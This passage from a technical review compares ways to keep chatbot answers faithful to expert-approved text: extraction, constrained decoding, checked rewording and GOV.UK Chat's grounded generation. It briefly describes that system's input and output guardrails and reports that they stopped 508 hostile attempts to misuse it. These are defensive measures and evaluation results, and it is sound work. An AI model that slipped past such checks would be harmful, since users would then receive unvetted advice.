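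The UCLH reference answers also consisted of guideline lines, which suits a system that returns lines. On the Somerset questions, where clinicians had written the answers, recall was 0.57 for line selection and 0.53 for copying, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both figures are low partly because a correct extract won't match a clinician's own phrasing. Copying had a higher F1 than line selection on all three sets, so line selection is preferable only if recall is given more weight than precision. That seems right for a hospital, if the extract stays short enough to read.

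Drafting an answer first helped with long documents. On the full NICE guidelines, this method had higher recall than line selection with two of the three models and produced shorter extracts with all three. The draft probably gives the model something specific to look for.

Developers can also use a search to shorten a long guideline before the model selects lines. In *SafeLLM*, this cut the NICE text from about 5,000 words to 800, and line selection then found more of the reference answers' medical terms than the other strategies did. But with DeepSeek-V3, line selection's recall of those terms was only 0.73, compared with 0.91 when the model had the whole guideline, presumably because the search had removed some of the relevant sections.

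*SafeLLM*'s subtitle presents extraction as an alternative to rewriting, but none of the four strategies lets the model write the final answer in its own words. Even the draft-first strategy discards the draft and returns guideline sentences. The study therefore ranks extraction methods but does not measure how much safer or less useful they are than rewriting. A fair comparison would need a strategy that lets the model write freely from the same guidelines, with clinicians rating both kinds of answer blind.

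### How generation comes back in

A list of extracted sentences can read badly, so developers may want a language model to write text around them. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) took this approach in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, their entry in a competition to answer questions about hospital patients from their medical records. One model picked the relevant sentences. A language model then wrote a template for the answer, and software inserted the sentences into it word for word. The records are not approved content in the sense used here, but the same method would work on a guideline.

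KR Labs' system scored 42.0 overall, against 30.7 for the organisers' baseline, which used a much larger model. The overall score is the average of a score for citing the right sentences and a score for resembling a reference answer. Most of the lead came from citations. The baseline cited few sentences, but most of them were essential (71.6% precision, 21.9% recall). KR Labs' system found more than twice as much of the essential evidence (56.8% recall), but about half of the sentences it cited were not essential (48.1% precision).

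These scores depend on which sentences a system cites, so they don't detect errors in the text around those sentences. In one published example, a patient had emergency surgery on a ruptured artery. The model's template began "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and software inserted three sentences from the record below it. One of them says that the wound is healing well, which can't have been a reason for the operation, so the template turned an exact quotation into a false statement.

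The competition also limited answers to 75 words. When an answer was too long, the model summarised it, so the user read the summary instead of the copied sentences. In the example, the summary dropped the word "immediately" from the account of the surgery and replaced the sentence on the wound with "See also" and the sentence's number. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge both problems. An operator could avoid the first by using a fixed, approved introduction such as "The record contains these passages", and the second by showing fewer sentences.

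Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such errors are common when a model writes its own claims and attaches exact quotations. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5-mini did best, with 78.3% of its claims fully supported. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without giving a starting date. In other cases, a model strengthened a recommendation or extended it to more patients than the guideline covered.

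Most of these claims weren't made up. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%. But a reader who trusts a claim because an exact quotation appears next to it is often relying on evidence that isn't in the quotation.

### Allowing only text from the corpus

In the methods above, the model can write anything, and software then replaces, repairs or rejects the output. Software can instead restrict the model's choice of each token, as Smart Reply did to keep its suggestions within a fixed set. When the output is restricted to text from a collection of documents, this is called corpus-constrained decoding.

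For a small library, the software can store the passages in a prefix tree, or trie, in which passages that begin with the same tokens share a branch. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example with three permitted strings, "soccer gloves", "used shirts" and "used soccer shoes". The model must begin with "soccer" or "used". After "used", it can write only "shirts" or "soccer", and after "used soccer", only "shoes".

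At each step, the software gives every token outside the permitted set A a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

P′(y) = P(y) / Σ P(a), where y is in A and the sum runs over every token a in A

In practice, the system sets the logarithm of each forbidden token's probability to minus infinity, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes. The paper also reports that simple implementations, which follow links from one node of the tree to the next, are too slow on the specialised chips that run large models.

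A prefix tree works well if every copy starts at the beginning of a passage. If the model may start copying anywhere in a large corpus, the tree needs a branch for every possible starting point and becomes very large. Developers can instead use an FM-index, a compressed index of the whole corpus. *Autoregressive Search Engines* (2022) notes that an FM-index is usually much smaller than the uncompressed text and can replace it entirely.

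The index works like a list of every token in the corpus, sorted by the text before it, read backwards. Tokens that follow the same phrase therefore sit together in a block. Suppose the corpus is "Call a doctor if the fever lasts. Call a nurse if the rash spreads." The block for "Call a" contains "doctor" and "nurse", so the model can choose either. The block for "if the" contains "fever" and "rash", but if the model has written "Call a nurse if the", the block contains only "rash". Each new token narrows the block, and the index stores counts that let the software find the narrower block without searching the corpus again.

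*From RAG to RICHES* (Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski, 2024) describes using an FM-index to let a model search and quote Wikipedia as it wrote. The time needed to find the permitted tokens depends on the size of the vocabulary, not the corpus.

Choosing the most likely permitted token at each step can lead to the wrong passage. Suppose a patient asks how long to take some tablets, and the library has two passages, "Stop the tablets if a rash appears" and "Keep taking the tablets for seven days". The model gives "Stop" a probability of 0.3, because it would normally continue with "after seven days", and gives "Keep" 0.2. It therefore writes "Stop", and the software forces it to finish the sentence about the rash, although the model gives that continuation a probability of only 0.01. If the rest of the other passage has a probability of 0.5, the rash passage as a whole has a probability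 of 0.003 and the other has 0.1, so the system has sent the passage that is about 33 times less likely under the model.

Jain and colleagues reduce this risk with beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once and compares their total probabilities. Beam search doesn't help if no passage in the library answers the question, because the constraint still forces the model to output one. As with selection, the library needs an entry meaning "none of these".

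If a copy can start anywhere, it can reverse the meaning of its source. When a leaflet contains "Do not stop taking the tablets", an FM-index also permits "stop taking the tablets", because those words appear in the corpus. An operator should require every copy to begin and end at a sentence boundary or, better, at the boundaries of a passage that an expert has judged safe to read alone.

The constraint can also make a system answer less often. Yeginbergen and colleagues let two small models write claims freely but allowed only text from the source documents inside quotations. If the output was invalid, the system tried up to three more times before declining to answer. On one set of general-knowledge questions, it failed about 40% of the time, perhaps because the documents didn't state the answer explicitly enough to quote.

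### Errors that exact copying leaves

A copied sentence can lose the context that gave it its meaning. Jain and colleagues give the example "He has 7M followers on Twitter", which is useless without the sentence that identifies him. In a guideline, the missing context may be a heading or an exception two paragraphs later. In their 2025 study, Ive and colleagues added the section name to the start of every line, which is a simple way to keep headings but doesn't help with exceptions elsewhere.

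*From RAG to RICHES* solved the problem differently in its main experiments, by quoting from a version of Wikipedia that a model had broken into short, self-contained statements, such as "Tom Cruise has 7M followers on Twitter". The quotations match that version exactly, but because a model wrote the statements, an operator who did this with a guideline would need experts to approve them before treating them as approved content.

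Omissions can result from how the model reads the documents or how developers prepare them. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that, in a set of biomedical questions that each came with five documents, 81.8% of citations pointed to the first two. In *SafeLLM*, an answer on when to discharge a patient with a kidney stone left out the criteria for the stone's size and position, because the guideline listed them in a table and the system used only plain text. The clinicians considered this a minor omission, but other guidelines list doses in tables. Highlighting the extract within the full guideline would help, because users could see what surrounds it.

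A system can also extract text when it should return nothing. Of the 100 passages that Recski and colleagues marked, 53 contained nothing relevant. With the prompt that encouraged broader selection, Mistral Small returned nothing for only 35, so it must have extracted text from at least 18 irrelevant passages. In *SafeLLM*, the prompt for choosing a guideline had the model pick the closest topic if none matched perfectly. A question that no guideline covers would therefore still reach the extraction step, and the user might get lines copied exactly from a guideline about a different illness.

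A system that chooses one guideline also cannot answer questions that need two. Ive and colleagues argue that this rarely matters on a hospital ward, because most acute questions concern a single problem and guidelines often have sections for patients with other conditions. It matters more for questions like one in *From RAG to RICHES*, which asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a certain film. One statement identifies her as Shirley Temple, and another gives her position as Chief of Protocol of the United States. An extractive system can safely show both statements, but the user has to connect them.

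If the model connects the quotations itself, it can draw the wrong conclusion even when the quotations are right. When asked who had a baby at 100 in the Bible, the system quoted one statement that Sarah was 90 when Isaac was born and another that Abraham was 100, then answered "Sarah and Abraham".

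## Rewording approved text and the drift in meaning

Text that experts approved for a leaflet or a guideline often makes a poor chat reply. It may be too technical, in the wrong language, or too cold for someone who has just described a frightening symptom, and it is written for a general audience when the user has asked about one case. Designers therefore let a language model reword it, as Lee and colleagues did with their nurse-written scripts on catheter care. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) describe a setting where the case for rewording is strong. Specialist panels at a German cancer centre write recommendations that patients can rarely understand, and doctors struggle to find time to write plain versions themselves.

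Since the approved text is only an input to the rewording, an operator can say only that the model usually keeps the meaning, which can still leave many errors. Suppose each sentence keeps its meaning with probability 0.99 and errors are independent. All the sentences in a ten-sentence reply then keep their meaning with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A service that sends 5,000 such replies a day would send about 480 with at least one sentence whose meaning has changed. To keep 99% of its replies free of such errors, it would need a probability of about 0.999 per sentence. In practice errors probably cluster, because a difficult passage can cause several at once, so fewer replies would contain errors but those replies would contain more on average.

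### Five kinds of drift

The sentences in this table are invented and are not medical advice.

| Kind of drift | Approved text | Reworded text |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | Leave at least six hours between doses. | Leave at least four hours between doses. |
| Lost condition | If you have kidney disease, take half the usual dose. | Take half the usual dose. |
| Dropped negation | Do not take these tablets with ibuprofen. | Take these tablets with ibuprofen. |
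| Hedge turned into a certainty | These tablets may make you drowsy. | These tablets make you drowsy. |
| Added recommendation | Drink plenty of water. | Drink plenty of water and cut down on salt. |

Real cases often combine several kinds of drift. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, quote a trial which concluded that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two once-weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and it added a claim about safety.

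Some additions are necessary. A plain version of a leaflet on anticoagulants has to explain what an anticoagulant is, and if the approved text doesn't, even a correct explanation will be text that nobody has approved. The annotation guide in *PERCS* (2025), a collection of plain-language medical summaries, has separate categories for wrong definitions, wrong synonyms and wrong background information, all of which take medical expertise to spot. Pakull and colleagues likewise didn't treat every addition as an error.

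### How to check a rewording

The most direct check is entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts have the same meaning if each entails the other, so a checker, usually a language model, asks two questions:

- Does the original entail the rewording? If not, the rewording claims something that the original doesn't support. Four of the five examples in the table fail here. The changed number passes, because anyone who leaves at least six hours between doses also leaves at least four.
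- Does the rewording entail the original? If not, the rewording has lost or weakened something. The changed number fails here, because a gap of four hours satisfies the rewording but not the original. Omissions fail here too. "Rest and drink plenty of water" entails "Rest", so a checker that asks only the first question would never notice that the water had gone.

Most useful simplifications fail on the second question, because they leave out detail on purpose. Somebody still has to decide which omissions matter.

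The checker can also be wrong. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly". Four models judged whether each passage had kept its meaning, first with only that wording changed, and then in a version where a model had also reworded everything around the altered sentence. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages in the first version and 60 of 77 in the second. GLM 5.3 Flash went from 0 of 74 to 18 of 78. The planted error was the same in both versions, so the surrounding rewording seems to have hidden it.

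Kaliutau's checklist, which told the judges to check every qualification, negation and frequency, helped a great deal. Three judges using it approved at most one altered passage each, though Gemma 4 31B still approved 19 of 80. The checklist may also make some judges too strict, since GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed.

Omissions are harder to detect than wrong statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) measures how well model judges separate sound clinical texts from flawed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of eight judges scored 0.811 when the flaw was a wrong statement and 0.575 when it was an omission. When set to wrongly flag 6.5% of sound texts, that judge caught only 8.3% of omissions.

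Numbers and names are easier to check, because ordinary software can extract every dose, date and drug from both texts and report any mismatch. But this check misses swaps, because "Take 2 tablets every 6 hours" and "Take 6 tablets every 2 hours" contain the same numbers, and "switch from warfarin to apixaban" contains the same names as the opposite advice. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) studied complaints reworded in the style of different people. Dollar amounts differed in only 0.3% of rewordings and years in 1.0%, but Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a material change in 3.3% of rewordings and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. Both models had caught at least 98% of deliberate alterations, but on these ordinary rewordings they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the true rate of drift remains uncertain.

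Researchers also use similarity scores, which compare the words of two texts or numerical representations of their meaning. Small edits barely change these scores. If a recipe's 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, nearly every word still matches. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, give this example to explain why they wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of document. Generic measures, including a model judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in those programs' scores.

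Experts can tell whether a change would matter to a patient, but *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes their review as "prohibitively slow and expensive" for routine checks. People also disagree about small differences in meaning. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 129 people which of two sentences expressed more certainty, and their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

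### Overgeneralised summaries and lost hedges

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the source texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. With a simple prompt, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them contained one, as did 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Only the Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. For most of the other models, an instruction to avoid inaccuracies increased the number of summaries with generalised conclusions, and ChatGPT-4o's count rose to 80.

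For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones by medical experts. The models' odds of generalising were 4.85 times the experts' odds. If experts generalised in 40% of summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 76%, which is roughly twice as often, not five times.

These figures probably overstate the risk for approved content. Unlike a summary, a rewording doesn't have to drop detail. The definition is also broad. It counts "the drug reduced pain" and "the drug reduces pain" as different claims, and the writers of a leaflet may well intend the second.

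Belem and colleagues tested whether newer models keep the source's degree of certainty when they reword it. In one example, a radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause. A model judge compared each source sentence with its rewording. The table shows how often the certainty changed for the largest model tested from each of three companies.

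| Model | Scientific findings, rewritten as news | Radiology sentences, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 18.6% |

In the radiology sentences, most of the changes made the claim more certain. In the news task, GPT-5.4 weakened claims more often than it strengthened them, so the direction of the drift depends on the model and the task. Claude did well in the earlier study but not on this measure.

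The radiology figures are high partly because Belem and colleagues chose half of the sentences because they contained hedges, and the judge counted even slight shifts. When five mostly smaller models rewrote whole radiology reports, they changed the certainty of 2% to 5% of the sentences that the judge could match to the original. If the same rates applied independently to each sentence of a ten-sentence reply, 60% to 82% of replies would keep the right certainty throughout. That is lower than the 90% in the earlier calculation, and it covers only one kind of drift.

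Lost hedges matter in medicine because a possible diagnosis may call for another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarise 1,200 clinical documents for other clinicians and rewrite them for patients. Without an instruction to preserve uncertainty, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and made about two in five hedged statements definite. Adding the instruction didn't fully prevent these changes.

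### Simplified medical text

Pakull and colleagues ran one of the more realistic tests, in which seven oncologists checked 50 plain-language texts that Llama 3.3 70B wrote from real cancer cases. The model wrote half of the texts from instructions alone and half with an added expert-written example for each section. Examples improved most of the automatic scores across the eight models in the study. But among the texts the oncologists checked, the number with at least one critical error, meaning one that could harm a patient, rose from 5 of 25 to 10 of 25. With so few texts the difference could be due to chance, but an operator who relied on the automatic scores would have chosen the version in which the oncologists found critical errors more often.

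The oncologists found errors in 16% of paragraphs but expected the texts to take little effort to correct. That makes the model useful for drafting when a doctor reads every text, but 15 of the 50 texts contained critical errors, which is too many for its output to go straight to patients.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *Prevalent knowledge omissions*, measured what simplification leaves out. Six models rewrote 100 medical abstracts in eight ways, including for middle-school readers and to make them longer or shorter. GPT-4 then listed the links in each version between a disease and its causes, symptoms, treatments or complications, and the researchers checked samples by hand. The models kept about half of the original links and added about 10% new ones. They lost links even when asked to lengthen the text. All six lost more at the middle-school level than at the postgraduate level, although most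 of the "middle-school" texts still scored at a high-school level on a standard readability formula. Prompts that targeted the most common losses made no significant difference.

An omitted link isn't always a mistake, because a patient may not need every mechanism in a research abstract. Links are also hard to count. Chen and Wang had to reclassify 65% to 86% of the links that first appeared to be new, because they were original links in different words. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern of many omissions and few additions. That pattern also depends on the task. In *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), which covers simplification across English and French, added information was the most common error.

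A review of earlier work, *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, is more reassuring. It covers 20 studies that checked whether simplified patient materials stayed correct and complete, and most reported high accuracy. Several relied on similarity scores, and GPT-4's rewordings scored as "near identical" to the originals, but such a score could easily stay high even if a rewording dropped a "not". In the one study where experts scored the similarity of GPT-4's rewordings numerically, the average was 0.72 out of 1.

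### Rewording a rewording

A system may reword the same text several times, for example when one model simplifies a guideline, a second translates it and a third adjusts the tone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case by having models translate short documents out of English and back 100 times. Another model checked how many of the facts in each new version were supported by the original.

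The choice of language made a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B lost little through French but much more through Thai. One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell on a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, the text had a bus receiving the fine. After 100 rounds, it had a small car receiving compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion. When each round passed through four languages, the original supported only about 5% of the facts in the resulting text after ten rounds, or 50 translations. These models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, so current systems should do much better.

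Current models still lose information over long chains of edits. Laban and colleagues gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounts file by category and merging it again. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The damage grew more slowly than it would have if each pair of edits had done the same proportional damage. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after two edits, which would imply about 56% after 20, but it scored 71.5%. The edits were also much more demanding than changing the tone of a reply.

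Belem and colleagues found that when models repeatedly did plain paraphrasing, most of the change in certainty came in the first round for scientific findings but kept growing over later rounds for radiology sentences. The share of radiology sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five.

When a model repeatedly rewords its own output, the text sometimes stops changing. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) contains examples that settle into a short cycle of versions and others that keep drifting. A text that has settled can still be wrong, because an earlier rewording may have introduced an error. Designers should therefore make every rewording directly from the approved original.

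### Following a therapist's script

Sometimes experts approve a procedure, and the model puts it into words. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with behavioural activation, a treatment that helps people with depression plan rewarding activities. With clinical experts, they turned the script of an older rule-based chatbot into a long prompt for GPT-4o. The prompt set out seven phases, with goals and sample dialogues for each, and GPT-4o wrote the messages itself. In early tests, more conversational freedom made GPT-4o follow the procedure less closely, so the team chose a fixed order.

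GPT-4o also played the patients in 48 sessions. Ten psychotherapists and trainees rated the transcripts from 0 to 6 on a scale designed for human therapists, on which 3 is satisfactory. The average rating was 4.03, and 13 of the 14 components averaged above 3. The chatbot scored well on planning activities (4.98). Its lowest score, 2.92, was for explaining positive reinforcement, the idea that rewards help people keep up an activity.

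The researchers counted all seven phases as completed in every session, based on markers that the model wrote as it moved through them. This count missed some failures. In one session the simulated patient asked broad self-help questions, and in another the patient kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" Both times the chatbot started answering questions and struggled to return to the treatment. In other sessions it accepted a patient's plan, such as an evening nap as an activity, without checking that it was suitable.

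The results suggest that a model can keep to the order of an expert's script, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform with real patients. The raters found the simulated patients far too easy (1.23 out of 6 for difficulty). None of the simulated patients disclosed suicidal thoughts, although some of their descriptions included them, so the crisis procedure was never tested. The study also had no comparison with human therapists or the rule-based chatbot. Kuhlmeier and colleagues recommend fixed templates for parts that need a set format, such as a mood diary.

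### Freezing, comparing and locking

Better instructions are the easiest remedy, but they only partly work. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the same certainty, changes in certainty fell from 64% to 42% of news rewrites and from 51% to 40% of paraphrases of scientific findings. Reducing the randomness in the model's choice of words had mixed results. It made generalised conclusions less likely in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty when the model always picked the most probable token.

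Freezing rewordings is much safer than generating them live. A model generates them in advance, experts compare each one with the original, and the system stores the approved versions and sends them unchanged. This restores the full guarantee because the system again only selects from approved text. Dave (2026), in *Who Reviews the Rewrite?*, points out that experts can check a text that an institution simplifies before publication, but not one that a patient asks a chatbot to simplify on the spot. Miftaroski, Zowalla and colleagues (2026), whose study prompted Dave's letter, agreed in *Authors' Reply* that these are distinct workflows.

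Experts have a lot to read if they must approve every reworded version in advance. If a library has 200 replies, and each needs three reading levels in four languages, they must approve 2,400 texts. At 50 words each, that is 120,000 words, and every change to an original means checking 12 versions again. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve the Readability*, a study of German health texts, suggests, without measuring it, that checking a model's version takes less time than rewriting the text by hand. These fixed versions also can't be adapted to a user's situation, except through slots.

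Showing the original beside the rewording makes the experts' comparison easier, and Kaliutau recommends it where exact commitments matter. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors in India who edited model-written answers about cataract surgery could see the changes highlighted, which helped them catch errors quickly. An operator can also show users both versions, so that they at least have the approved text. But a user who needed a plain version may not be able to spot a mistake in it, and one who needed a translation can't read the original.

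Locking protects the doses, dates and thresholds in a reply while the model rewords it. Software replaces each one with a placeholder before the rewording and puts the approved values back afterwards. It rejects the reply if a placeholder is missing or appears twice. Pakull and colleagues locked larger pieces by fixing the structure and standard parts of each document in software, so doctors had to review only the sections the model filled in.

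An operator should lock the words around a number as well as the number itself, since a placeholder for the number alone would let "above 38 °C" become "below 38 °C". Even a locked sentence can lose its meaning if the text around it changes. In Kaliutau's test, the altered sentence appeared word for word in all 80 rewrites, but 20 of the 24 rewrites reviewed had a possible change elsewhere.

An operator can combine these remedies by freezing versions of the most common replies and allowing live rewording of the rest only with locked details and an automatic check of meaning. If a rewording fails the check, the system can send the approved text unchanged. A false alarm then only makes the reply somewhat harder to read, so the operator can make the check strict.

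## Writing new answers from an approved collection

In grounded generation, the model writes a new reply from passages retrieved from the approved collection. Unlike rewording a single text, this lets it combine information from several, and it can also fit the reply to the user's situation. For example, someone who has just had a baby may need official pages on leave, benefits and childcare, and most of each page will concern other people's circumstances.

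GOV.UK Chat is an unusually well-documented example. The Government Digital Service, which runs the British government's website GOV.UK, built the first prototype in July 2023 and released the chatbot in its phone app in 2026.

### How GOV.UK Chat builds a reply

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the parts of the system. Its official record from October 2025, *DSIT*, gives more detail on the system's scale and models.

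GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages. Before the chatbot takes any questions, a filter removes whole types of document, mainly those likely to contain personal data. In October 2025, about 100,000 pages remained. The filter relies on metadata, such as the type of document, so it can't detect unclear or incorrect sentences. The chatbot depends on whoever approved each page for publication to catch those. The filter also limits what the chatbot can answer. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the collection excludes the detailed manuals of HMRC, the tax authority.

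Software then splits the pages at their headings into about 700,000 passages, roughly seven per page. Each passage keeps the headings above it and a description of its page. When a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the search index. The chatbot can therefore use a correction without anyone approving new replies, which frozen rewordings would require.

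When a user sends a question, simple pattern-matching rejects it if it contains something like an email address or a card number. An input guardrail, a separate call to a language model, checks for attempts to misuse the system. The model also acts as a router, choosing from a fixed list of strategies. It can greet the user, decline a request for advice, ask what an ambiguous question means, or pass a genuine question on to the search.

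The search compares meanings instead of words. An embedding model, Amazon's Titan, turns the question and every passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p the passage's. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

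The most similar text may come from the wrong kind of document, so software re-ranks the search results using weights that staff gave to each document type. Suppose an old news story has a similarity score of 0.84 and a weight of 0.7, while a current guidance page has a score of 0.80 and a weight of 1. If the software multiplies each score by its weight, the story drops to 0.59 and the guidance page comes first. Re-ranking can't recover a passage that the search never found.

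The model then receives the question and the best passages, with instructions to use only GOV.UK guidance and cite the pages it uses. If the guidance answers only part of the question, the model gives a partial answer and directs the user to the closest page. In October 2025 the model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model is also instructed to ignore what it learned in training, but unlike in verbatim extraction, no software enforces this limit.

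Finally, an output guardrail checks the finished reply. The team added it in July 2024, after hostile testing exposed problems that the team didn't think better prompts could solve, according to the Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024). The team considered using a separate model call for each rule, which is more transparent and flexible but slower and more expensive than checking all the rules in one call. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* lists personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric among the things to exclude, and the October 2025 record adds checks on tone and quality. None of these descriptions mentions comparing each claim with the retrieved passages. The team measures groundedness, or how closely replies follow the retrieved content, when it evaluates the system, but a polite, well-written reply with the wrong income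 threshold might still pass the live check.

### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports two public pilots. On the web, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. In a test version of the app, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, which the team credits to its data scientists and better models.

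Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the 10% of answers judged inaccurate addressed only part of the question, and the post doesn't give separate counts for incomplete and false answers. If the 10% figure comes from the 1,338 in-scope questions that the team reviewed in the app study, its sampling error would be less than two percentage points. The reliability of the automated assessments matters more, and the post doesn't specify how much of the assessment was automated.

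GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of in-scope questions. In the web pilot, some users had got no answer because of how they phrased a question, so the team let the chatbot ask for clarification. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only answered questions, then about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90), about 9% received an inaccurate one, and 12% received none.

Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. The team prioritized accuracy over speed, and is considering streaming, which displays the start of a reply while the model is still writing the rest. The output guardrail checks whole replies, so with streaming, users could read a sentence before the guardrail could block it. The team says it would have to redesign some guardrails before adding streaming.

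In a survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The post lists only 45 responses, so the 95% confidence intervals run from about 60% to 86% for usefulness and from about 50% to 78% for satisfaction. These ranges assume that the respondents, who made up at most 7% of the testers, were typical. In an earlier trial with 1,000 users, nearly 70% found the responses helpful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to ICAEW's *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions*. The later survey is too small to show whether better accuracy made users happier.

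The guardrails also stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate reply. If those attempts were typical and independent, the true success rate of such tricks could still be as high as 0.6%. The count also includes only the attempts that the team recognised.

### The launch and after

The chatbot became available in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, and that it performed as well as it had in the recent pilot. The app had 563,000 registered users at the launch (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so only about 1.4% had tried the chatbot.

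In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the chatbot as experimental. New users see a warning that AI can make mistakes, and every answer links to the guidance it is based on. The United States followed in September with America.gov, which draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026).

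The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), an outside group that publishes tax guidance for the public, tried the chatbot on common tax questions in May and judged its accuracy on tax to be below 90%. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praises the chatbot's answer on whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest must file a tax return, which gave the correct £10,000 threshold and added that other factors might still require a return. Other answers were wrong or misleading. LITRG's sample was much smaller than the one behind the 90% figure, and tax questions may be harder than average because the answers depend on so many personal details.

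### How general models answer the same kind of question

A general model can also answer questions about government from what it learned in training. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested how well 11 models do this. The Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London, led the work.

The researchers collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write questions and reference answers from them, using online forum posts as a guide to how people phrase such questions. The dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 question-answer pairs. Seven models answered 7,355 of the questions, and four OpenAI models answered samples of 500. In the main test, the models received only a question and basic instructions, with no documents to consult.

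A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each reply into claims and checked whether the reference answer supported each one. If the reference answer contains K facts and supports S of the reply's N claims, precision is S ÷ N and recall is S ÷ K, capped at 1. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The researchers counted abstentions separately and left them out of the F1 scores. They measured length as N − K, the number of claims in the reply minus the number of facts in the reference answer.

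| Model | Mean F1 | Median F1 | Abstained | Extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
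| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

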